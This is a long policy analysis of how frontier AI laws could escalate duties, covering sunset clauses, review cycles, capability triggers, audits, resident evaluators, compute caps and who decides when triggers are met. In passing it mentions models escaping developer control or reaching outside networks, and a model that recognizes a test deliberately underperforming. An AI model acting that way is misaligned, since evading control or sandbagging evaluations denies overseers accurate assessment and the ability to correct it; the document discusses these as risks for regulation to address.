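Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, and propose amendments where appropriate. If it finds a serious gap, Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a new law. The compute threshold is easier to change because Article 51 lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states vote to block it.

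The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its thresholds without new legislation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Commerce Department would have to consider whether to raise the 10^26 compute threshold or the spending and revenue thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers. Officials would have to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. A review that can only narrow a law is closer to a gradual sunset. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "adjust" in the bill.

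### What happened when two laws lapsed

Since 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The program depended on a temporary authorization that Congress had renewed several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew it again, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill without a full Senate vote, and the authorization expired on July 28.

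When the chemical security program lapsed, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) immediately lost its authority to inspect plants or make them carry out their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. CISA estimated that about 160 inspections a month did not take place, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reports that more than a third of past inspections had found a security gap. If the missed inspections were typical, six months without them left more than 300 gaps undiscovered.

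Plants also lost the ability to check staff against the government's terrorist database. CISA estimated that over four months they had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without that check. The program had identified somewhat more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over its lifetime, so few missed matches were likely, but even one could have mattered a great deal. These figures come from the agency that lost its powers, and they count missed checks rather than attacks.

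Some of the benefits outlasted the law. HSToday published an estimate that the program had improved security at high-risk plants by nearly 60% on average, partly through cameras, alarms and fences, which plants have little reason to remove. Most of what a frontier AI law produces is less durable. Published safety frameworks would stay online after a sunset, but incident reports and audits would stop, and a framework written for one generation of models would soon provide little information about the next.

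Six months after the chemical rules lapsed, leaders of the regulated industry were still pressing Congress to renew them. A law can therefore expire even when nearly the whole House and much of the affected industry support it, so the prospects for renewing a law that its industry dislikes look worse.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress let it expire on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and revived it in mid-November in the bill that ended the shutdown. That extension lasted until January 30, 2026, and the next ran to September 30. As that date approached, Faegre Drinker (2026) advised companies considering a new federal program for reporting software vulnerabilities to watch the deadline, because a lapse could change the legal risk of taking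 part.

Companies could still share information during the 2025 lapse, so the harm is harder to count than missed inspections. The short extensions also did harm, because companies could not know whether the protection would exist in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes the lack of a long-term renewal partly to political objections to CISA, the agency, which are separate from whether the law works. The Great American AI Act draft would have extended the law to 2035, a much longer term than it gave its own AI rules.

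Congress did not study either law and decide that it had failed. Some laws with sunset clauses never expire. Supporters of AI preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which the Center for American Progress (2025) regards as a narrow and clear precedent with a sunset. Congress passed it in 1998 to stop states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A three-year ban on state AI laws could also become permanent.

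### Whether a time limit is worth having

The best argument for a sunset is that legislators will know more later. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen describes a temporary law as a way for the legislature to act on early evidence and then decide again with better evidence. He thinks this is particularly useful for newly recognized risks, when legislators know little and may overreact. Frontier AI fits that description well.

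How much Congress learns depends on the evidence the law produces before the vote. If Congress had enacted the Great American AI Act at the end of 2026, it would have had two annual reports from CAISI and perhaps four rounds of audits before the sunset three years later. That would be useful evidence, but the draft exempted audit reports from public-records requests, so outsiders would have struggled to contest the official account.

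Sunsets may also make a bill easier to pass, because skeptics may accept a three-year law more readily than a permanent one. The evidence from AI is thin. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the draft's three-year preemption with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The shorter version attracted six sponsors from both parties, but it also came with real federal duties, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The same six sponsors then dropped the three-year limit from the FRONTIER Act, so they evidently did not think it essential.

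Bullock worries that federal legislation could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, because Congress passes AI laws so rarely. A sunset forces a vote, but a Congress short of time can extend the old text unchanged, as it has done with the cyber-sharing law, which leaves the framework just as outdated but less secure.

Opponents gain most from frequent expiry dates. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others. To be in force in year ten, a law with a nine-year sunset has to survive one renewal, and a law with a three-year sunset has to survive three:

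0.8³ ≈ 51%

Opponents can also use each deadline to demand concessions, including on unrelated matters. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions let politicians collect repeatedly from the groups that want them renewed. The AI industry would presumably pay to keep preemption, but there may be no group willing to spend as much to keep the audits.

A short life also discourages investment. Imagine an auditing firm that must spend $15 million to qualify as an IVO and would then earn $4 million a year. Under the three-year draft, audits could begin as late as the end of year one, leaving two years of earnings, or $8 million. If r is the probability that Congress renews the law for three more years, the firm expects to recover its money only when

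8 + 12r > 15

so r has to exceed about 58%. Under a nine-year law with the same start, it would earn $32 million without any renewal. The numbers are invented, but the draft depended on firms like this one, and few existed. Developers would have a similar reason to delay. A company that received an expensive recommendation in the final year could promise to study it and wait for the sunset.

A short sunset seems a poor choice for duties that need new institutions. It works better for individual emergency orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order restricting a dangerous model would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after at most 90. The Secretary of Commerce could renew a final order after making a new finding based on current facts. The developer would get regular reconsideration, and an order that is still needed could continue without action by Congress.

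### Reviews that start before the next date

AI abilities can change considerably between reviews. At the eight-month halving rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold becomes outdated as follows.

| Clause | Interval | Fall in the compute needed for a given ability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's recommendations | 1 year | 2.8-fold |
| FRONTIER Act's threshold review | 2 years | 8-fold |
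| Great American AI Act's sunset | 3 years | 23-fold |
| EU AI Act's full evaluations | 4 years | 64-fold |
| ARI's sunset | 9 years | About 11,600-fold |

Nobody should take the last figure literally, since a trend measured over a decade may not last another nine years, and ARI would have the regulator revise its threshold well before then. But even two years is too long to go without reviewing a compute threshold. Legislators could reasonably keep a multi-year review cycle for broad questions, such as which agency should be in charge, if officials could reconsider thresholds and tests much sooner.

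Washington's response to Anthropic's models in 2026 shows how quickly events can move. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By June 12, according to Bullock, the government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5. In practice, this meant Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the legal authority potentially questionable and notes that the company had no due process. An annual review would probably have missed the episode. Officials had no procedure for urgent cases, so they used a law written for another purpose.

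The Great American AI Act draft had a good trigger for off-cycle review. If new information or an unexpected ability meant that an earlier audit finding no longer held, the auditor had to tell CAISI within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The developer then had seven days to say what it would do, and the auditor had to judge whether that was enough. CAISI could also order an extra audit after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. But these procedures would have applied to one developer at a time. If several auditors found that the same standard test no longer worked, the procedure did not oblige CAISI to replace it for everyone.

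ARI's blueprint is meant to give regulators warning of changes across the industry. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research, and report any material shift within four business days of discovering it. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up progress in every other area of risk and move faster than the standards cycle. These filings could lead to closer examination or tighter reporting duties, but the safety standards themselves would not change until the next cycle. Until then, the government would have only its emergency powers to deal with a danger that the standards did not cover.

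A statute could close that gap by letting defined events, such as material-change filings from two developers or failed tests at several, trigger a review of the standard itself. The regulator would need access to the underlying evidence and authority to issue an interim rule. It would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to issue the rule or publish its reasons for declining, because otherwise a review could stay open indefinitely.

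A stricter and simpler default for compute thresholds would be to halve them every eight months unless the regulator published evidence for a different figure. None of the state laws, the EU AI Act or the two federal texts does this. A threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years without a vote. It would soon cover some harmless models, so it should trigger only light duties such as testing, and the regulator should be able to exempt a model quickly. If efficiency gains slowed, companies would have a strong incentive to produce evidence for a higher threshold.

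## What a trigger sets off: audits, safeguards, licensing and limits

A trigger can impose anything from a yearly audit to a cap on the computing power a company uses to improve its models. Heavier duties do more harm if the trigger turns out to have been wrong. They also need more preparation, because a government cannot require audits without auditors or approve releases without tests it trusts.

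| Duty | What the developer must do | Main cost | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Open its records to an auditor, usually once a year | Fees and staff time | Auditors, and a standard to audit against |
| Resident evaluators | Give outsiders standing access to staff, systems and unreleased models | Fees, plus a new route for leaks and theft | Skilled, vetted evaluators and someone to assign them |
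| Minimum safeguards | Reach a level of protection that the government sets | Engineering work, and some lost usefulness | Evidence about which safeguards work |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission | Delay | Reviewers, and tests good enough to justify a refusal |
| Limits on development | Do less of some kinds of research, or do them later | Lost progress | A way to measure that research inside the company |

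The order is approximate, since a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions may cost less than hosting evaluators all year. The main burden of approval rules is probably delay. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so a three-month wait would keep a company's public models about four points behind those of a rival that did not have to wait.

### The regulatory pyramid

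The idea that regulators should escalate in steps comes largely from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. The book describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and, if a company keeps breaking the rules, moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally loss of the company's license. Companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is a shutdown will rarely use it, so the middle steps make the threat of enforcement believable. The regulator also has to move back down when a company cooperates, or the company gains nothing by cooperating.

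Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same pyramid to whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and detailed government rules near the top. Between these is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them and the government enforces them. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar in that officials can penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but they don't require an agency to approve the framework first.

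Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made the main criticism in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They argued that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels because there is no time to try the lower ones first. They also doubted that regulators could easily return to the lower levels, since punishment damages the relationships that persuasion relies on. The first objection plainly applies to frontier AI, since no regulator would send a warning letter and wait a year if a model was already helping someone make a pathogen.

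The pyramid also fits AI imperfectly because it tracks how a company behaves, whereas an escalating AI law should mostly track what the company's models can do. A scrupulous company that builds a very dangerous model needs strong safeguards, even though it has done nothing to deserve a penalty. If a statute treats heavier duties as punishment, a developer that reports a new danger will look like an offender, which gives developers another reason not to report dangers.

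### Audits and the FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The federal FRONTIER Act adds duties as companies grow. It has three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
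| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months | A safety framework that meets federal minimums, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and reports on catastrophic risk |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

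A company leaves the bill's lowest tier only if it meets both a spending and a revenue threshold. Spending is a reasonable guide to how capable a company's models are likely to be, but revenue is a poor one. A stand-alone laboratory that sold nothing while it worked on a single very powerful system would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, and would not have to write a safety framework, let alone hire an auditor.

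Like the audit that Illinois will require from 2028, the yearly audit in the large tier checks whether the company has kept to its framework and the law. The IVO has the harder job of assessing whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are good enough, and it may see unredacted records at any time. The bill's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

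Read literally, that benchmark tolerates more danger from more useful models. If B is the expected benefit, M the harm from a catastrophe and p its probability, the model passes when

B > pM, or p < B/M

If the benefit B is $50 billion and the harm M is $1 trillion, a model could pass with a chance of catastrophe, p, just under 5%. Doubling the benefit would raise the limit to 10%. The developer and its customers would get much of the benefit, while the public would bear most of the harm. Few voters would accept a one-in-twenty chance of disaster on those terms, so Congress would do better to cap p as well.

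ARI's blueprint would eventually let private verifiers check compliance, because they can compare a company's conduct with a published text. The government would never delegate the judgment of whether a framework is adequate, since that judgment also shapes the next set of standards. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, takes the opposing view in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. He argues that outside experts can keep up with the technology better than officials can, and that the model avoids "freezing a single test into law". They could both be right. Experts can estimate p better than a legislature can, but how large a p the country should accept is a political decision that a contractor should not make.

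### Evaluators inside the company

An annual auditor sees little of what happens between visits. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would place state-chosen evaluators inside the largest developers. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the requirement would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that spent that much would be covered even if it had no revenue.

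The bill would also make developers assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. In *RTFB*, a reading of the bill texts, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. He strongly endorses the bill, provided legislators fix some technical problems.

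Bauer-Kahan's office argues that the public knows about the past year's loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them. The number of incidents supports this argument. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models accessed outside networks. Someone with ongoing access to the logs might have noticed a pattern long before the company disclosed it.

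Evaluators may see more than they can disclose, as METR's did at Anthropic in October. AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order the disclosure of information about a critical safety incident. That should help after an incident, but it is less clear how the public would learn of a worrying trend. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their outlook. Having the state assign evaluators stops a company from choosing a lenient one, but the state would probably also need to rotate them to stop them from becoming lenient.

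Almost none of these duties depends on a trigger. A company above the threshold would have to meet them whether or not its models were dangerous. The developer makes the pre-release assessment itself and does not have to wait for the state's approval, so the assessment is less like a license than it sounds.

### Minimum safeguards that can only get stricter

Auditors need a standard to check a company against, and current state laws let the company write its own. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. ARI's plan is more detailed and would require each framework to cover five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomous behavior, including loss of control. For each, the developer would state how it tests for the risk, which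 results would require it to respond, and when it will notify federal authorities.

The developer would therefore still write the capability triggers, but federal examiners could find a threshold inadequate if it was set too high. After the first round of filings, the regulator would periodically tighten the minimum, using the industry's best practices, government analysis and independent research. A safeguard that one company had shown to work could become compulsory for all companies in the next cycle.

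This gives companies mixed incentives. A company with a cheap safeguard would be glad to demonstrate it, particularly if rivals would find it expensive to copy. But a company with a costly safeguard might keep quiet about it, because it could never drop the safeguard once the regulator had made it part of the minimum. The regulator would need its own research to find safeguards that companies could use but had not offered.

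ARI also has an unusually strict rule for disagreements. If the parties dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until they resolve it. This would give developers a strong reason to answer an examiner's questions quickly. But it could also let a single examiner hold up a product with a weak objection, so the rule needs a deadline and a quick appeal.

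### Power to block a release

A full licensing system would make every developer wait for permission before releasing a covered model. The two federal plans and the two main California bills would not do that, and Amodei's company does not call for it either. But according to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A written approval rule with deadlines and a right of appeal might be less of a burden than that.

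Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover companies that use more than 10^25 operations to develop a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research) and publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would publish a review of each company's latest report and say where it disagreed.

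The framework holds that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but it offers the means as options for legislators. Under the option it describes in most detail, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
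- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Three of the four conditions concern the quality of the evidence and would be fairly easy to prove. They would also make the evaluation duty hard to ignore, because a company that gave its evaluator too little access could be barred from releasing its next model.

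An optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency then could not act on a danger that an intelligence service had found but the developer and the evaluator had both missed. Anthropic wants to prevent arbitrary use of the power, and it has an obvious interest in doing so after the export controls on Fable 5 in June. Still, a narrow exception for dangers that the government can prove to a judge would have little downside.

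The framework suggests that legislators begin with lighter enforcement and revisit the choice as models improve and evaluators mature. This plan escalates but has no trigger, so moving to heavier enforcement would require a future vote, as it already does in the states.

### Limits on development

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate a company's internal operations most closely. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on the same day as AB 1, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and independent evaluators would check the reports. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the deployment of frontier models and require more research into their risks.

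Descriptions of the bill differ on how much of it would apply automatically. Focal News reports that companies would face a cap on the share of computing power they devote to recursive self-improvement and a waiting period before using new models internally to train others, and that the office would adjust both every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* also mentions a cap, but says the office could set limits, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, or require a minimum share of computing for safety only after making findings and reviewing less burdensome options. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could lead to full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. Requiring findings protects companies from arbitrary limits, and also gives them findings to challenge in court each time the office acts.

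A cap on a share of computing power has an odd effect. Let s be the maximum share for restricted research, R the computing power used for it, and O the power used for everything else. Then

R ≤ sO / (1 − s)

If s were 20%, for example, a company could use one unit of computing power for restricted research for every four it used for other things. A company with many customers could do more of this research than a small laboratory, and could raise its limit by selling more. If its total computing power doubled in a year, so would its allowance. To keep the allowance constant, the office would have to cut s from 20% to 10% over the year, or by about 16% of its current value at each quarterly review.

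Companies would also have a reason to relabel restricted work as safety research or customer service, so the reliability of the monthly figures would depend on how those categories are defined. Mowshowitz notes that Roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI, approves of AB 1 but worries about caps on a fraction of compute. A fixed cap would not depend on sales, but officials would have to decide how much research each company could do.

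The waiting period is simpler to check. Suppose a company uses its newest model to help build a successor, which takes four months. If the company had to wait two months before using the newest model, the cycle would take six months at most. The delay would be less than two months, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, which he would not have done a year earlier, because he now believes recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That belief in effect served as his own trigger for supporting heavier duties. If SB 53 had included a trigger, those duties might already be in place. Instead, the legislature must pass a new bill, starting in January 2027, and send it to a new governor, Xavier Becerra. A companion bill, SB 11, would go further and impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark'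 AI bills* (2026) describes the package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns.

### How much depends on a trigger

| Proposal | Applies from the start, once the law is running | Applies only if a condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and IVO assessment, according to size | Emergency orders |
| ARI's blueprint | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, government examinations, quarterly filings | Responses at the thresholds in each framework; examinations for cause; private verifiers; emergency orders |
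| Anthropic's framework | Testing and risk reports, with outside evaluation within six months | Fines, release bans or restrictions after a violation, if legislators choose that option |
| AB 1 | Risk assessments, resident evaluators, faster incident reports | Emergency orders |
| SB 27 | Monthly reports with independent checks, and a cap and waiting period in some accounts | New or tighter limits, after findings |

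None of these proposals includes a statutory capability threshold that would trigger a requirement for auditors, resident evaluators or licensing. Most of the heavier duties would apply to every company above a certain size, and most of the conditional ones would apply only after a violation or in an emergency. A developer whose model became considerably more dangerous, but posed no imminent threat, would often have the same legal duties as before. ARI comes closest to filling this gap, with thresholds that developers write and the government examines.

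There is a good argument for dropping the triggers. If dangerous models already exist, a legislature can require audits now and avoid a long dispute over whether a test result counts. Audits are also cheap enough that many false alarms would be acceptable. But proposals without triggers lose the main political advantage of an if-then commitment, because skeptics who expect no dangerous models have to pay for the evaluators anyway. They also leave a large gap between routine oversight and a shutdown order, and Ayres and Braithwaite would expect officials to hesitate to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act allows daily fines of up to $1 million, which partly fill this gap, but fines punish companies that break the rules and cannot make a law-abiding company's model safer.

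### Whether enough auditors exist

Anthropic, which would be a customer for evaluations, acknowledges that a mature evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist. ARI disagrees with Anthropic about who should evaluate frontier models, but it also writes that "no healthy IVO market exists today" and is not sure that one will ever emerge. In October, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory AI audits.

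Demand for evaluators could be large even with few developers. Becker expects SB 27 to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, so evaluators would have to verify 60 reports a year. He said the cost was still undecided. In the last phase of ARI's plan, two verifiers would examine each developer in each of five risk areas, which would require 50 examinations per cycle for five developers. One firm could do several, but verification firms and AI companies would compete for the same few specialists in biological weapons or loss of control.

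Other laws will also increase demand for auditors. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a new California law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Checking a chatbot for child safety takes different skills from testing whether a model can escape its developer's control, but both require people who understand AI systems and can write a finding that survives a legal challenge.

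If an audit mandate takes effect too early, developers may be unable to hire an auditor, and officials will then have to excuse them. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, very large developers would have nobody to hire if the Under Secretary had not yet licensed an IVO. Inexperienced firms may also enter the market and approve whatever they see, which could be worse than no audit because it would falsely reassure people. But few investors will fund an auditing firm before the law guarantees it customers, so a legislature that waits for a mature market may wait indefinitely.

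The proposals handle this differently. Anthropic would require an outside evaluator within six months of enactment, while urging public funding and standards to help new firms develop. California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to set up a framework for IVOs, which could build the profession before any frontier law depends on it. ARI would have the government do the work first, in three phases:

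1. Government examiners conduct every examination.
2. In each risk area, the government and one accredited IVO, which the developer chooses, both examine the company.
3. The developer chooses one IVO for each risk area and the government assigns another.

Before private firms took on examinations in a risk area, an official would certify, against fixed criteria, that the area had enough accredited capacity. The government would keep conducting a share of examinations in every area and phase so that it could reproduce the private firms' results. This is a sensible use of a readiness condition because government examiners would keep conducting all the examinations if ARI's private market never appeared. Under the automatability triggers that O'Keefe and Frazier proposed, a missing tool would postpone the duty itself.

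It does move the staffing problem to the government. ARI expects the government to have too few staff rather than unqualified staff, which seems optimistic because it would be competing with AI companies for the same people. ARI proposes special hiring and pay powers like those a national laboratory might have, but Congress might not fund them every year.

### Keeping auditors independent

A market with only five customers threatens auditors' independence even if every auditor is honest. An IVO with two clients of similar size would lose about half its income if one left, and banning it from owning shares in its clients does not remove the pressure to keep them. The FRONTIER Act would forbid material misrepresentations in IVO reports and require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how independent the IVOs were, but each company would still hire its own IVO.

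Anthropic proposes stronger protections. Evaluators might have to disclose their funding and wait before taking certain jobs, and developers could pay into a common fund. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators. ARI's final phase would give each company one examiner it chose and one it did not, so officials could look for examiners that were regularly more lenient with clients that chose them.

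The best evidence for such rules comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

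The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. The rechecks will also be hard to copy for AI, because two honest evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it would help a terrorist, while an inspector can simply measure a smokestack again. ARI's plan for the government to repeat some private examinations is probably the closest substitute.

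### Coming back down

The proposals explain how duties begin in far more detail than how they end, partly because their drafters expect AI to keep getting more capable and so see little need to provide for an end. It is also harder to prove that a danger has gone than to show that it exists. Supporters may worry that companies will use any provision for ending duties as a loophole, and opponents who hope to defeat or repeal the whole law have little reason to improve it.

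Most of the existing provisions for ending restrictions apply to restrictions on a single company. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. Anthropic's release ban would end when the developer had corrected the violation. SB 27's quarterly reviews could presumably loosen limits as well as tighten them. Under the FRONTIER Act's size tiers, a company that shrinks below a threshold no longer has the extra duties, although its existing models remain just as dangerous.

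ARI's proposal would not allow standards as a whole to be loosened. Regulators could add risk areas but not remove them, and each cycle's safety margin would have to be at least as high as the last. The main argument for this is that safety commitments tend to erode under competition. Developers can now revise their commitments at will, and when one company weakens its commitments, others find it harder to keep theirs. Under a one-way rule, companies could invest in safeguards without worrying that a rival would lobby the requirement away at the next review.

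But a one-way rule also preserves every mistake in the strict direction. Suppose that the right standard never changes, and that at each review the regulator sets it one step too high or one step too low, with equal probability. If standards can move both ways, the next review can correct an error. If they can only rise, the standard stays too high after the first strict mistake. The probability that this has happened after n reviews is

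1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is about 94% after four. Regulators who knew that they could never correct a strict mistake might also set weaker standards to begin with. And a company stuck with a useless test would have nowhere to turn except the legislature, where it might ask for the repeal of the useful tests too.

ARI partly answers this by keeping the margin of safety constant and letting the technical requirements change. The regulator could accept a cheap new safeguard if it protected the public as well as an expensive old one. That works where someone can measure the protection, for example by how often attempts to get around a filter succeed. It works less well for loss of control, where experts disagree on how to measure the margin.

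A two-way rule can require more evidence to relax a duty than to impose it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model flagged by two independent tests had an 81% probability of being dangerous, and licensing made sense above 33%. One clear result would lower the probability to 32%, just enough to lift the licensing requirement. But the developer has an incentive to seek that result, and a model that recognizes the test may deliberately underperform. A legislature could reasonably require two clear results from different evaluators, at least one chosen by the state, before relaxing a duty that a single further test had imposed.

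## Who decides that a trigger has been met

A trigger takes effect only if someone concludes that its condition has been met. A legislature can try to do without a decision-maker by making the trigger self-executing, so that the heavier duty begins without further action by an official. Otherwise, it can assign the decision to an agency, an independent verifier, or itself, through a fast-track vote with limited debate and a deadline.

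| Who decides | Speed | Room for error | Exposure to pressure | Challenge in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (self-executing) | Immediate, once someone has measured | Nobody can excuse a case the measure gets wrong | Falls on whoever measures, and on the legislature | Mostly about whether the measurement was right |
| Agency | Days to months | Can weigh context, and can also misjudge it | The president and the companies | Evidence, procedure and the meaning of the statute |
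| Verifier | Days, if it already works inside the company | Expert, but knows only its own clients | The client that pays it and the government that licenses it | Constitutional doubts if its finding binds on its own |
| Legislature | Weeks at best | Can weigh anything, with little expertise | Very high | Little, since the result is a new law |

Most triggers are less automatic than they look. A date requires no judgment, but someone has to count the operations for a compute threshold or run the test for a capability threshold, and current state laws leave that to the developer. If the developer gets it wrong, the duty applies but nobody performs it until an official notices. Once the result is in, though, a self-executing trigger removes officials' freedom to wait. That is very useful where officials usually fail by hesitating, as bank supervisors did before Congress required them to act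 when a bank's capital falls too low.

A statute can also combine decision-makers. Suppose an agency and a verifier each recognize 80% of dangerous models and wrongly classify 10% of safe ones as dangerous, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either one can set off the duty | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

Letting either one act alone suits a cheap duty such as an audit. Requiring both to agree protects companies from a mistaken ban on release but misses more than a third of the dangerous models. In an emergency, it may be better to let one official act at once and have someone else review the decision soon afterward.

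### What Congress can leave to a later fact

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a company that wants to escape a trigger may argue that Congress gave that power to someone else. The Supreme Court has used this argument to strike down only a few federal statutes, all in 1935 and 1936.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff law that let sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods enter duty-free. If the president found that an exporting country charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption, and rates already written in the statute would apply. Importers objected that the president was making law. The Court disagreed, because Congress had chosen both the condition and the consequence, and the president only had to determine whether the condition held.

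Congress went further in the tariff law behind *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). The president could change a tariff by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad, so he decided both whether costs differed and how much to change the tariff. President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is still the test for delegating such power.

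In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied that test to the charge that pays for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Congress had set no rate or cap, but it had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect an amount "sufficient" for programs that the statute described in some detail. Six justices thought this limited the agency enough. The three dissenters would have enforced the doctrine more strictly.

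An AI law that required an outside audit once an agency found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen would be close to the law in *Field*, and about as safe from challenge as a delegation can be. A law that let an agency impose whatever duties it thought wise once AI became "dangerous" would be easier to challenge, because the agency would decide both what counts as dangerous and what duties follow. These cases limit what Congress can delegate. State courts apply their own constitutions, and some restrict delegation more strictly.

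*Consumers' Research* is also relevant to verifiers. A private company calculates how much money the phone and internet programs need, and the challengers argued that it was exercising government power. The Court concluded that the company only advised, since the commission could reject its figures. An AI statute is therefore easier to defend in court if a verifier's finding goes to an official who decides. A clause that automatically banned a model based on a private auditor's report would invite a constitutional challenge, particularly from a company that suspected the auditor of favoring a rival.

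### The automatic deficit cuts of 1985

Congress's most famous attempt at a self-executing trigger was meant to constrain Congress itself. The 1985 deficit law, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors, set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the target by too much (in most years, more than $10 billion), across-the-board spending cuts would bring it down. Half the cuts would come from defense and half from other programs, though Congress exempted Social Security, interest on the debt and several programs for the poor.

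The cuts followed a fixed sequence:

1. The president's budget office (OMB) and Congress's budget office (CBO) each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts, program by program.
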